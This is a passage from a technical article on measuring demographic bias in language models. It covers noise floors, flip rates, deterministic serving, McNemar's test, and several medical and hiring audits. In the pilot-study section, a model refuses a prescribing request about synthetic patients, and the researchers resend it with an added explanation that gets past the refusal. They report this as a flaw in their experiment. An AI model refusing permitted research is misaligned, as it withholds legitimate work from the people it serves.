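Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, $T$ is the temperature, and $u_i$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the program calculates from the seed. With this kind of noise, called Gumbel noise, the token with the highest noisy score is a correct random sample from the softmax probabilities. The noise depends on the seed and not on the rest of the batch, so the same prompt and seed give the same answer if the scores are also the same. SGLang therefore offers the seed together with batch-invariant computation.

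A seed of this kind could make name-substitution tests much more sensitive. In the unpaid-rent case, the probability of *blame* at a temperature of 1 was 88.1% for Jamal and 73.1% for Greg. If the researcher gives each name its own random numbers, the verdicts will differ in about 32% of pairs, and in more than a quarter of those only Greg will be blamed. If the server instead gives both prompts the same noise and the model answers in one token, changing Greg to Jamal can only turn *no blame* into *blame*. The verdicts then differ in 15% of pairs, the difference between the two probabilities, and only Jamal is blamed in each. The advantage fades when the model reasons first, because after the two texts diverge the same noise no longer applies to comparable choices.

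Commercial services may not guarantee repeatable output. When OpenAI added a seed setting to its API in 2023, it promised only a best effort at repeatability, and it returned a system fingerprint so programmers could detect configuration changes. Bellibatlu and colleagues could set neither a seed nor a temperature for their two Claude models because they accessed them through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Even when a request with a seed succeeds, the seed may not have been used, because an intermediary can drop a setting without reporting an error, as OpenRouter does with temperature for Claude Opus 4.7. Researchers can test repeatability by sending the same prompt and seed several dozen times, at different hours, and comparing the verdicts.

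### Making a server repeatable

Batch-invariant software adds the numbers in each sum in the same order, whatever the batch size. For some operations, this only means using the same method for every batch, even when another would be faster. Horace He's version of matrix multiplication, the most common operation in a language model, was about 20% slower than Nvidia's standard library.

Attention, the step in which the model combines information from all the earlier tokens, is harder. For a long text, the software may need to divide the sum among several cores. Ordinarily it chooses the number of parts and makes them equal, so 1,000 entries might be split into four parts of 250 at one moment and eight of 125 at another. He instead fixed the size of the parts, so a sum over 1,000 entries is always split into three parts of 256 and one of 232, no matter how many cores are free.

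Deterministic mode has become faster since the first version. On a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, He's server took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests in its normal mode, 55 seconds in the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after he improved the attention step. LMSYS and others report that his method is 61.5% slower than normal mode, which is the figure after that improvement. SGLang's own deterministic mode was on average 34.35% slower than its normal mode with two of the three attention programs it supports, and around 45% to 55% slower with the third. When LMSYS ran sets of 50 trials to check the output, a single prompt produced as many as 18 different outputs in normal mode, while every prompt produced only one in deterministic mode.

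At its release, this mode worked only for dense models, which use all their learned numbers for every token. It did not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which use only a selected part of those numbers for each token. DeepSeek V3 and the large Qwen model from He's Feynman test are both of this type. vLLM's *Batch Invariant Feature and Performance Optimization* (October 2025) reported that vLLM, another widely used serving program, had basic support in place and that DeepSeek V3 was on the list of tasks.

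LLM-42, a later proposal, avoids running the slower software for every step. The server generates text at full speed, then checks the recent tokens by recomputing them in a fixed order. It keeps the tokens before the first mismatch, discards the rest and continues from there. Checking existing tokens is quicker than generating them because the server can process them all at once. The amount of extra computation depends on how often the check fails, because the server must generate some of the text again after each failure.

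Yuan and colleagues reduce the rounding errors instead of fixing the order of the sums. Their system, LayerCast, stores the model in 16 bits to save memory but calculates in FP32, where each rounding step is 65,536 times finer than in BF16. The order then matters only when two tokens' scores are extremely close. Their FP32 results still vary slightly, so the method doesn't guarantee identical output, but unlike a fixed order on one machine, it also protects against changes of GPU. Horace He notes that his own calculations may come out differently on another type of GPU or another version of PyTorch.

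Only the server's operator can adopt any of these remedies. An auditor of a commercial model has to accept the company's configuration and measure the noise that remains. A researcher with her own hardware can more simply send one request at a time to the same machine with the same software, so that the batch never changes. This is slow, but it needs no special program, and He's account implies that it should be enough. For a larger test, SGLang's slowdown of about a third adds less time than running every prompt twice.

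### A repeated answer is one observation

Adding numbers in a fixed order makes the result repeatable but not necessarily accurate. In the example with eight numbers, the exact score of *blame* was 9.028, ahead of 9.01 for *no blame*. A server that always gave the whole sum to one processor would get 9.00 every time and would always return *no blame*. Another deterministic server might always split the sum and return *blame*. A researcher using either server would find a noise floor of zero and could not tell from the results that the case was a near-tie.

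Determinism can also make weak evidence look overwhelming. Suppose she runs the broken-promise case 100 times for each name at temperature zero on a deterministic server, and gets *blame* 100 times for Jamal and never for Greg. Under a standard significance test, which assumes that the 200 answers are independent, the probability of such a split by chance would be far less than one in a billion. But 198 of the answers are copies of the other two. The copies show only that the server is repeatable, not whether the difference would remain if the landlady had lost two months' rent instead of three. To learn whether the group matters, she has to use her 200 requests on different names, wordings and cases.

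## Comparing a name's effect with the model's disagreement with itself

When a model samples its answers, repeated runs show how often it disagrees with itself. A researcher needs that number to interpret the flip rate between two names. Bellibatlu and colleagues derive the exact relation between the two rates, which is a problem for anyone who measures bias by counting flips. A name that shifts the probability of a verdict by ten percentage points adds only one point to the flip rate expected from noise alone, and even that difference can disappear if the researcher measures the noise for only one of the names.

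### The noise floor of one prompt

Let p be the probability that the model answers *blame* when the tenant is Greg. Two independent runs disagree if the first gives *blame* and the second *no blame*, which has probability p(1 − p), or the other way round, which has the same probability. The noise floor is the sum of the two:

$$f = 2p(1-p)$$

The floor is 4% when p is 0.98, 32% at 0.8, 48% at 0.6 and 50% at 0.5, which is the maximum with two possible verdicts. A model with a floor of 44% is therefore close to tossing a coin.

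The researcher doesn't know p, so she runs the prompt several times and compares every run with every other. If k of her R runs end in *blame*, the estimate is the number of disagreeing pairs divided by the number of pairs:

$$\hat f = \frac{k(R-k)}{R(R-1)/2}$$

Ten runs make 45 pairs. If three runs end in *blame*, 3 × 7 = 21 pairs disagree, so the estimated floor is 21/45, or 47%. Putting the observed share of 0.3 into the first formula would give 42%. That method underestimates the floor on average because it in effect also compares each run with itself.

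In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) applied the same calculation to older kinds of software. They typically trained 101 versions of a classifier on different random samples of the same data and counted how often two versions agreed about the same person. Their measure, self-consistency, is one minus the estimate above. In a dataset about which prisoners will reoffend, two versions agreed less than 70% of the time on about half the people. For nearly a quarter of the people, they agreed only about half the time, which made the prediction arbitrary. This variation came from the random choice of training data, whereas the variation in a name-substitution test comes from running the same model again.

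Checking that the totals stay the same can miss changes in individual outcomes that comparing pairs of runs would reveal. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), rerunning an AI judge with nothing changed moved the overall score by about one point but changed 21.2% of the individual outcomes. Bellibatlu and colleagues make a similar point about a 2025 medical audit by Omar and colleagues, who reran 100 cases five times on nine models and found no significant difference between the repetitions.

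### From the floor to the flip rate

Now let q be the probability of *blame* for Jamal. With one run for each name, the two verdicts differ with probability

$$d = p(1-q) + q(1-p)$$

If the name has no effect, q equals p and this becomes 2p(1 − p). The expected flip rate between two names that make no difference is therefore the noise floor, where a researcher might have expected zero. If p and q do differ, the formula rearranges into the result that Bellibatlu and colleagues report:

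$$d = \frac{f_{\text{Greg}} + f_{\text{Jamal}}}{2} + (p-q)^2$$

The flip rate expands to p + q − 2pq, and the average of the two floors expands to p + q − p² − q². Subtracting the average from the flip rate leaves p² − 2pq + q², which is (p − q)².

Suppose that *blame* has a probability of 0.5 for Greg and 0.6 for Jamal. Two runs with the same name then disagree at a rate of 0.50 for Greg and 0.48 for Jamal, so the average floor is 0.49. The flip rate between the two names is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.50, so the ten-point effect raises it only 0.01 above the average floor. A researcher who measured the floor for Greg alone would compare a flip rate of 50% with a floor of 50% and find no effect.

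With these numbers, a bigger effect wouldn't help her, because it wouldn't change the flip rate. The model blames Greg in a random half of its runs, so his verdict differs from any other verdict half the time. Even if the model blamed Jamal in every run, the flip rate would still be 50%.

When she uses only the first name's floor, the expected gap between the flip rate and the floor is (q − p)(1 − 2p). This depends heavily on where p happens to be. In each row below, the name Jamal raises the probability of *blame* by ten points:

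| *Blame* for Greg / Jamal | Greg's floor | Jamal's floor | Flip rate | Flip rate minus Greg's floor | Flip rate minus average floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% / 10% | 0% | 18% | 10% | +10 points | +1 point |
| 20% / 30% | 32% | 42% | 38% | +6 points | +1 point |
| 50% / 60% | 50% | 48% | 50% | 0 | +1 point |
| 80% / 90% | 32% | 18% | 26% | −6 points | +1 point |

The last row shows why a real effect produced fewer flips than no effect in the first section's ten-case example. The second name moved the model closer to certainty, so its verdicts varied less.

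The researcher therefore has to run both prompts repeatedly, which gives her an estimate of q as well as p. She can then subtract one from the other to get the size and direction of the effect, neither of which she can determine from the flip rate.

The second floor is also useful on its own because, as Cooper and colleagues point out, a system can discriminate by being more arbitrary toward one group. In one widely used dataset, they found less consistent predictions for men than for women. Suppose a model always blames Greg in half the cases and never in the other half, but has a 50% chance of blaming Jamal in every case. Both get *blame* 50% of the time, but only Jamal's verdict in a given case can change from run to run.

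The identity assumes two possible verdicts and independent runs. With more verdicts, such as the five that van Nuenen and Sachdeva allowed, the last term becomes half the sum of the squared differences in the probability of each verdict. If the researcher gives both names the same seed, the runs are no longer independent, and the flip rate can fall well below the average floor. In the unpaid-rent case, shared random numbers reduced the flip rate from 32% to 15%. The researcher then has to measure the noise between runs of one prompt with the same seed. That noise is zero on a server that repeats its calculations exactly.

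### A flip rate near the floor

A name's effect raises the flip rate by the square of its size, so small effects barely change the rate. A difference of five percentage points in how often people are blamed or hired adds a quarter of a point to the flip rate, while a difference of 20 points adds four.

Detecting such a small excess takes a very large number of cases. With 10,000 cases like the one at 50% and 60%, the flip rate would typically vary by about half a point by chance, so the one-point excess would be hard to distinguish from random variation even if the researcher knew both floors exactly. The signed difference in the same 10,000 pairs of verdicts would be much easier to detect, at about ten points, or some 14 times its typical chance variation.

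A flip rate close to the floor is thus weak evidence that a model treats two groups alike. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* uses this baseline and states that a flip rate below the floor cannot be attributed to the demographic change. This is a sensible caution against calling every flip discrimination, but a flip rate below the floor doesn't rule out an effect. If the rate were reliably below the first name's floor, the natural explanation would be that the second name had made the verdicts more predictable, as in the last row of the table. A flip rate well above the floor is better evidence of an effect, though it doesn't show the effect's direction. In *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026), for example, one model had a flip rate of 5.41% and a baseline of 1.33%.

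A low flip rate does limit how large the effect can be. For independent runs, the probability that two verdicts differ is at least the difference between p and q, so the average effect cannot exceed the expected flip rate. Young and Matthews's *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias in emergency triage, describes a flip rate of 0.5% as statistically indistinguishable from noise. The low rate is more reassuring than the match with noise, because it means gender probably changed no more than about one verdict in 200, whatever the noise floor was. A flip rate of 30% would allow a much larger effect, even if it matched a noise floor of 30%.

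### Counting which way the verdicts flip

If the name has no effect, a flip against Jamal and a flip against Greg each have probability p(1 − p). The researcher can therefore ignore the pairs in which the two verdicts agree and treat each remaining pair, which statisticians call discordant, as a coin toss. McNemar's test, which Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947, is based on this idea.

Let b be the number of cases in which the model blames only Jamal, c the number in which it blames only Greg, and n = b + c. The exact version of the test calculates how often n fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as this:

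$$P = 2\sum_{i=0}^{\min(b,c)} \binom{n}{i}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^n$$

If b equals c, P is set to 1. Suppose there are eight flips, seven against Jamal and one against Greg. Of the 256 possible sequences of eight tosses, nine have at most one head and nine have at most one tail, so P = 18/256, or 0.070, just above the usual significance cutoff of 0.05. P is the same whether the eight flips came from 20 cases or 2,000. With five flips the test cannot reach significance, because even five in the same direction give P = 2/32, or 0.063.

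The exact test is stricter than it needs to be. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated the false-alarm rates of five versions under 9,595 combinations of sample size and probabilities. At a threshold of 5%, the exact version raised a false alarm 2.0% of the time on average and never more than 3.7%. They recommend a version called mid-p, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from P. For the seven-to-one split, that probability is 8/256, so P falls from 0.070 to 0.039. Their own example, a study of 21 children's airways before and after a stem cell transplant, has the same split. The false-alarm rate of mid-p stayed within 5% in all 9,595 combinations, although no theorem guarantees that it always will. The two versions can put the same verdicts on opposite sides of the threshold, so a researcher should choose one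 before collecting data.

McNemar's test does not require an estimate of the noise floor. Each case can have its own p, which the researcher does not need to know. The cases only need to be independent, because if p is the same for both names within each case, noise is equally likely to produce flips in either direction. One run per name in each case is therefore enough to test whether the model leans toward one group overall.

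The same data cannot show which cases produce the overall lean toward one group, because the model's answer in any one case could have changed between names by chance.

### Effects in opposite directions

A name can also raise the probability of *blame* in some cases and lower it in others. A model might judge Jamal more harshly than Greg in disputes about money and more leniently in disputes about family. If the two kinds of case are equally common and the effects equally strong, the flips toward and away from *blame* will balance, and McNemar's test will usually show no significant difference.

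Bellibatlu and colleagues simulated this using verdict probabilities taken from the observed behaviour of their main medical model. They generated one verdict per case under each of two patient descriptions. The second description had no effect in one scenario, added ten points in every case in another, and in a third added ten points in half the cases and subtracted ten in the other half. They repeated each simulation 2,000 times. The table shows the share of simulated tests in which the exact McNemar test found a significant difference.

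| Cases | No effect | Ten points up in every case | Up in half the cases, down in half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 50 | 0.4% | 14.6% | 1.5% |
| 100 | 1.3% | 44.2% | 2.1% |
| 300 | 2.9% | 94.4% | 5.2% |

With 300 cases, the test nearly always detected the uniform effect and almost never detected the opposing effects. The flip rates were similar, at 12.2% for the uniform effect and 11.7% for the opposing effects, compared with 7.8% when there was no effect.

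Most of the rise from 7.8% to 12.2% is extra noise under the second description, so it doesn't show that counting flips works better than the identity implies. Many of the model's verdicts were already certain, and shifting a certain verdict by ten points makes it slightly uncertain, as in the first row of the table of names. The excess over the average of both floors was only 0.7 points for the uniform effect and 0.6 for the opposing ones. Presumably it fell short of the full point because a probability of 100% cannot rise.

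A researcher who suspects opposing effects can sort her cases into types before the test and apply McNemar's test to each type, though each type will have fewer flips. Otherwise, she needs to run both prompts repeatedly in each case.

### The floors of six medical models

For their measurements, Bellibatlu and colleagues wrote software called FairMedAgent, which takes a model through the care of an invented patient, from triage and tests to prescribing and paperwork. The model chooses the tests, but each test always gives the same result for the same patient. Of the 16 patients, four came from early drafts, and the other 12 were a clear, an intermediate and a borderline case in each of four areas of care. The researchers did not choose any case for being unstable.

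One of the six yes-or-no decisions was whether the patient was highly urgent, meaning in one of the top two levels of a standard five-level triage scale. Ten runs for each of the 96 combinations of patient and decision gave 4,320 pairs of runs. For the main model, which the calling software identified as Claude Haiku 4.5, the two answers differed in 374 pairs, a noise floor of 8.7% (95% confidence interval 5.6% to 11.7%).

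Five more models went through the same cases. Every figure in the table is the percentage of pairs of runs that disagreed when nothing about the patient had changed:

| Decision | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 5 | Qwen3 4B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Phi-3 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 2.2 | 2.1 | 0 | 5.7 | 6.0 | 6.2 |
| Any opioid | 2.5 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 5.6 | 9.0 | 11.1 |
| Referral | 7.5 | 3.7 | 0 | 0 | 33.1 | 44.4 |
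| High urgency | 7.6 | 6.7 | 0 | 26.5 | 43.9 | 31.0 |
| Admission | 14.2 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 4.6 | 22.1 | 31.2 |
| Caution about controlled substances | 17.9 | 20.0 | 10.4 | 14.7 | 14.9 | 18.1 |
| All six decisions | 8.7 | 6.7 | 2.5 | 9.5 | 21.5 | 23.7 |

The overall floors range from 2.5% to 23.7%, and nothing in the models' descriptions predicts their order. The two smallest models of known size, Qwen3 4B and Phi-3 Mini, are at opposite ends of this range. Each model ran at its own default settings, which may account for part of the differences. Sonnet also had six runs per patient instead of ten. None of the six models is among the largest current ones, so anyone auditing one of those has to measure its floor separately.

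The overall floor is a poor guide to any single decision. Mistral's floor is 9.5% overall, but the model gave the same answer about referral in all ten runs for every patient. If changing patients' race flipped 5% of its referral decisions, an auditor who compared that with the overall floor would dismiss it as noise, even though the model's referral answers had not varied between runs. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend reporting the floor separately for each decision.

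The noise is also concentrated in a few patients. In 75 of Haiku's 96 combinations of patient and decision, all ten runs agreed. All 374 disagreements between pairs of runs came from the other 21 combinations, where about 40% of pairs disagreed. Some of the 75 may also show disagreement if run more times, because a verdict with a 95% probability has a 60% chance of coming up ten times in a row.

This concentration makes the floors lower than the overall rates of each decision would suggest. Haiku admitted patients in 64% of runs. If every patient had the same 64% chance of admission, the floor would be 46%, but it was 14.2%, because the model admitted some patients every time and others never. In general, the average floor across cases is

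$$\bar f = 2\bar p(1-\bar p) - 2\,\mathrm{Var}(p)$$

where $\bar p$ is the average probability of a yes and $\mathrm{Var}(p)$ is the variance of that probability between cases. Rare decisions also tend to have low floors, and Haiku sent patients to intensive care in only 14% of runs. But rarity does not account for the eightfold spread between its quietest and noisiest decisions. As a fraction of what identical patients would produce, the floor still varies from 5% for opioids to 42% for caution about controlled substances.

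Sixteen patients are too few to rank the decisions reliably. For Haiku, the confidence interval excludes zero only for admission and for caution about controlled substances. After six runs per model, Bellibatlu and colleagues thought they had found two groups of models that were noisy on the same decisions. The pattern disappeared after four more runs for five of the models, and they withdrew the claim.

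### Whether the noisiest question was too vague

Caution about controlled substances varied more between runs than any other decision for three of the six models, including both Claude models. The urgency rating follows a published handbook and the choice of painkiller follows published guidance, but the prompt gave no criteria for checking a patient's prescription record or judging the risk that someone would misuse or resell the drug. Bellibatlu and colleagues cannot tell whether the answers vary because the judgment is close or because the model interprets the question differently from run to run.

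At temperature zero, three of the four local models answered this question the same way every time, so the noise in their verdicts came from sampling. Vagueness could still explain why sampling had so much effect, by leaving the probability of a yes far from both 0 and 1.

The table offers some support for the idea that answers vary because the question is vague. The floor for this question lies between 10.4% and 20.0% in all six models, whereas the floor for referral ranges from zero to 44.4%. When very different models vary by similar amounts, the question is a plausible cause. But a clear definition did not guarantee stable answers. The urgency rating is defined in a handbook, yet its floor in Mistral, Llama and Phi-3 Mini was higher than the vague question's floor in any model. Each of these estimates has a wide margin of error, and nobody has checked the explanation directly by repeating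 the test with criteria added.

Other studies have found that the question affects how consistently a model answers. *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026) had a DeepSeek model fill in the same 44-question form about the same paper eight times. On a scale where 1 means identical, the answers had an average similarity of 0.66 overall and 0.92 for the paper's publication details. That measure compares wording, which varies more when a question is open-ended. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that AI judges scored more consistently when their criteria were more detailed, though that study varied the prompt instead of repeating it. According to *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025), models can often guess requirements that a prompt leaves out, but not consistently.

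A low noise floor does not prove that a question was clear, because a model can misread a vague question the same way every time. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, gave three models programming tasks with ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory instructions. One existing task called for the maximum value in a list of whole numbers, decimals and text. The models returned the largest number of any kind every time, but the task's writer had wanted the largest whole number. In one collection of tasks, a model consistently settled on a single wrong reading in about 10% of tasks with the original instructions and over 50% with deliberately flawed ones.

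In a name-substitution test, the name might change how the model reads the question. "Is Greg to blame?" could mean that he behaved badly or that he owes the landlady money. If the model takes the question as a moral one more often for Greg and as one about debt more often for Jamal, its verdicts will differ even if it would judge both men alike under either reading. In *Disentangling Ambiguity from Instability in Large Language Models*, Ziletti and D'Ambrosi (2026) separate variation in interpretation from variation in the answer by treating them as two stages, for questions put to medical databases. They recommend clarifying the question when the interpretations vary and sending the answer to a human reviewer when the model is unstable.

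The researcher could do something similar by asking about morals in one version of the prompt and about money in another. If the noise floor drops sharply in both, the vague wording was causing much of the noise. If the difference between the names also disappears, the name was probably affecting how the model interpreted the question. If real users ask the vague question, she should still report the result for the original wording, since those users get the verdicts it produces.

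### A pilot with four patients

Before the main study, Bellibatlu and colleagues ran a pilot that did vary the patients' demographics. They gave a model four patients under a reference description, apparently a white man with private insurance and fluent English, and then under eight others, with one run each. The model made six decisions per patient, which gives 24 verdicts to compare for each description. Three of the eight were controls: an exact copy of the reference, a version that mentioned eye colour, and one with an invented nationality, to check whether the model reacted to any unfamiliar word.

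| Description compared with the reference | Verdicts that flipped, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Exact copy | 5 |
| Eye colour added | 2 |
| Invented nationality | 1 |
| Black woman on Medicaid | 6 |
| White man with limited English | 4 |
| Black man | 3 |
| White woman | 1 |
| White man on Medicaid | 0 |

A quarter of the verdicts for the Black woman on Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people on low incomes, differed from the white man's. The exact copy, in which nothing was changed, produced only one flip fewer, and the other four demographic changes each produced fewer flips than the copy did. Without the copy for comparison, the result for the Black woman would look like a finding.

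Two results looked more serious. The decision on controlled substances flipped for three of the four patients under each of two changes to the description, one to a Black woman on Medicaid and the other to a man with limited English. If that decision has the 17.9% floor from the main study, three or more flips out of four would happen by chance about 2% of the time. Because the floor is itself uncertain, that probability could be anywhere from 0.1% to 7.6%. Such a result could also have appeared in any of 30 combinations of demographic change and decision, and the two findings are not independent because both comparisons used the same single reference run.

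Bellibatlu and colleagues then discovered that the prompts had not been identical. The model had declined the first prescribing request for the reference description, and the request was sent again with extra text explaining that the patients were synthetic. Only the reference description had this text. Two of the six decisions, opioids and caution about controlled substances, come from the prescribing step, so eight of the 24 verdicts in every row, including the row for the exact copy, were compared with verdicts from the reworded prompt. The exact copy's five flips may therefore not be due to noise alone. The extra text may have made no difference, since the white man on Medicaid received the same 24 verdicts without it as the reference did with it, but nobody can now separate its effect from that of the demographic label.

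Bellibatlu and colleagues discarded the two results and do not claim that the pilot showed a disparity. They changed the software so that it repeats a declined request word for word, but have not reported a clean rerun. Even with perfect prompts, four patients would have been too few for a statistically significant result, because the exact McNemar test gives P = 0.125 when a decision flips for all four in the same direction.

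In both the pilot and the main study, the researchers invented patients and stated each one's race, sex, insurance and fluency in English in an explicit line. Real medical records more often convey these details indirectly, through a name, an address or a doctor's choice of words. A model that gives the same verdict whether the label is "Black" or "White" might still respond differently to the names Greg and Jamal.

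## Audits that measured both the demographic difference and the noise

Young and Matthews tested both demographic labels and names in their audit of pain treatment, and measured how often each model changed its answer when the patient stayed the same. Racial minority patients in the United States receive less pain treatment than White patients, and a model trained on medical writing could have learned the same pattern, but they found hardly any sign of it. Their earlier audit of emergency triage, *EQUITRIAGE*, reports much larger effects of gender, but they ran a repeat test on only one of its five models.

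### Eight patients with the same pain

In a pilot, the cases included the patient's own pain rating, and two of the four models copied that number every time. Copied ratings cannot differ by race, so Young and Matthews replaced the patient's rating with descriptions of behaviour, such as pacing the room or guarding a leg.

Young and Matthews drew their main evidence from 50 cases in Q-Pain, a public collection written by a clinician. The models rated each patient's pain from 0 to 10 and chose between no opioid, the low dose and the high dose. Young and Matthews gave the patient one of eight identities, combining gender (man or woman) with race or ethnicity (White, Black, Hispanic or Asian). They either stated the identity or implied it through a first name, and ran each version three times at a temperature of 0.7.

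In November 2026 the researchers collected 58,080 answers from 24 configurations of 17 models, where a configuration is one model at one reasoning setting. All 24 configurations answered six cases that the researchers had drafted with the help of a language model, and 17 of them also answered the Q-Pain cases. The researchers compared the other seven identities with the White man on every outcome, making 1,386 comparisons. Of these, 25 had a p-value below 0.05, and none remained significant after a correction for the number of tests.

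On the Q-Pain cases, changing the patient changed the answer only slightly more often than repeating the same prompt did. The median difference was half a percentage point, and the largest was 4.2 points.

This closeness is weaker evidence than it looks, because an effect raises the flip rate only by the square of its size. For a yes-or-no decision, a shift of about seven percentage points in the probability of a yes in each case would raise the flip rate by only half a point. If the probability rose in some cases and fell in others, the shifts would also cancel out in the averages.

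The two rates also have to come from comparable pairs. In the smaller first study, with stated identities, Google's open model gemma3 12B changed its opioid decision in 17.9% of repeats but in only 5.7% of pairs with different patients. The pairs with different patients shared a seed, while the repeats did not. When Young and Matthews used different seeds for both, the rate for different patients rose from 5.7% to 19.3%.

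### Six differences that favoured Black patients

A narrower correction, applied to the seven comparisons for one outcome in one configuration, left six significant differences, all from Q-Pain cases that stated the patient's race and sex.

| Configuration | Outcome | Patient | Difference from the White man (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reasoning off | Pain rating | Black man | +0.15 points (0.07 to 0.23) |
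| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reasoning on | Pain rating | Black man | +0.15 points (0.06 to 0.23) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reasoning on | Opioid offered | Black man | +10.3 percentage points (4.0 to 17.7) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reasoning on | Opioid offered | Black woman | +10.0 percentage points (3.3 to 17.3) |
| gpt-oss 120B, low effort | Pain rating | Black woman | +0.16 points (0.07 to 0.25) |
| Beam 501B, reasoning on | Pain rating | Black woman | +0.17 points (0.08 to 0.27) |

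All six differences run opposite to the disparity in human medicine. They are not all independent, because four come from one model and both opioid differences use the same answers about White men. If DeepSeek refused those men unusually often by chance, both differences would be larger.

The models probably rate Black patients' pain slightly higher than White patients' pain. When the prompt stated the patient's race, 15 of the 17 configurations did so on average, usually by a few hundredths of a point. When names signaled race instead, 12 did. Young and Matthews suggest that training has made models careful when a prompt mentions race, but they did not test this.

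The analysis also added some noise. One adjusted p-value moved from 0.064 to 0.044 between two interim analyses, although its data had not changed, because the test used 10,000 random patterns and adding another model to the audit changed which patterns it drew. Young and Matthews increased the number of patterns to 200,000 and gave each comparison its own draws.

The choice of model affected the recommended dose far more than the patient's identity did. For the White man, llama3.2 3B recommended the high dose in 93% of answers and gemma3 in 6%. Gemma3's rate was about 25 points higher through a commercial service than on the researchers' workstation, which ran a compressed copy with different software. An audit of one configuration is therefore weak evidence of how another will treat patients.

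### Showing that a difference is small

A study that finds no significant difference may have been too small to detect one, so a researcher who wants to claim that two groups receive nearly equal treatment needs an equivalence test. She chooses a margin, the largest difference she considers unimportant, then calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference and claims equivalence only if the whole interval lies within the margin. This amounts to two tests at the 5% level, one for each direction of difference. A small study usually fails to show equivalence because its interval is too wide.

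Young and Matthews used a margin of one point for pain ratings, half the change that earlier research on chronic pain had found clinically important. All 574 differences in ratings fell within it. One point is a wide margin for a comparison between groups, so they also tried narrower ones. Of the 238 differences on the Q-Pain cases, 237 were equivalent within a quarter of a point, and the other was equivalent within 0.253.

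These results are consistent with the significant differences in the table. A Black man's pain rating can be reliably higher than the White man's, by 0.15 points, and still be reliably within a quarter of a point of it.

Some null results in the audit deserve less confidence than others. In the first study, llama3.2 gave each of the six cases one fixed rating, regardless of the patient's identity or the seed. Its demographic differences were therefore exactly zero, but such a model would also keep the same rating after many changes that should affect it.

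The opioid decisions allow weaker conclusions. With only six cases, the audit could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points. On the 50 Q-Pain cases, 229 of the 238 differences in opioid offers were equivalent within ten points, but only 170 were within five. For the high dose, 222 were equivalent within ten points and 118 within five. For either decision, all the comparisons were equivalent only within a margin of about 16 points. Young and Matthews cite a study of emergency patients with similar pain in which 45% of women and 56% of men received an opioid. Most of their comparisons exclude an 11-point gap, but some do not.

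Nine of the 17 configurations also offered an opioid to the White man at least 95% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B offered one to everybody. The clinician who wrote the 50 cases had recommended an opioid in all of them, so the cases don't test whether a model would treat patients differently when the decision is difficult.

In a benchmark on charitable aid, Martin Lukk found that the same models favoured minority applicants when they rated applications one at a time and penalised some of them when they ranked applications side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, looked for this reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage, and based their margins on Lukk's benchmark. They put 12 profiles from each field under 40 names, five for each combination of race and sex, and asked five models for ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings.

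None of the 36 planned comparisons remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In hiring, Black names received ratings 0.047 points higher than White names on a five-point scale, with a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.092. Lukk had reported a difference of 0.090 points. The equivalence test used that figure as its margin and put the difference below 0.084, so Black names may have a small advantage, but probably a smaller one than Lukk found. The shortlisting rate differed by 0.2 percentage points, with an interval from −0.5 to 0.2.

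For rankings, the margin was 0.067 positions, the largest penalty in Lukk's study. With their original 150 sets of four applicants, Vohra and Ravikiran could not rule out a penalty that large in hiring. After seeing this result, they added 600 sets without changing the margin, and could then rule out a hiring penalty above 0.052 positions. They did not add sets to the lending and triage rankings, where a penalty of 0.067 remains possible.

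Vohra and Ravikiran sent each prompt only once, at temperature zero, so they did not measure run-to-run variation. Two of the services added sampling that the researchers could not control, and they warn that their bounds make no separate allowance for it. Independent noise in individual answers should already have widened their intervals, because it adds to the scatter between applications. A change that affected many requests at once would not add to that scatter in the same way.

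### Planted disparities as a positive control

As a positive control, auditors can plant a known disparity in the data and check whether their analysis finds it. If it doesn't, a null result from the same analysis is only weak evidence that there is no disparity.

Vohra and Ravikiran planted four disparities in their triage rankings:

| Planted disparity | Recovered disparity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
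| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The estimates follow the sizes of the planted disparities, but the intervals for the two smallest include zero. The analysis could therefore detect a large disparity but was unreliable at the small sizes in dispute. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge this and give more weight to their equivalence tests.

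Planting a disparity in the rankings tests the analysis but does not show that the models associated the names with race. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) asked three models to guess the user's race from the prompt. GPT-5.2 answered "Black" 99.3% of the time when the prompt stated that the user was Black, but only 8.6% to 35.6% of the time, depending on the list of names, when the prompt contained only a name common among Black Americans. It may have answered "unknown" while still associating the name with race. If a model does not associate the names with race, a name-substitution test will find no racial difference, even if the model treats people differently when the prompt states their race.

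Vohra and Ravikiran also gave the models four identical applications under names suggesting four races and allowed tied rankings. The models tied the applicants every time. They did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties may not reflect caution about race, and this type of test could not have revealed a preference. The main ranking test therefore used four applications that differed in quality, with each race appearing equally often at every level of quality and in every position on the list.

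### Urgency ratings for men and women

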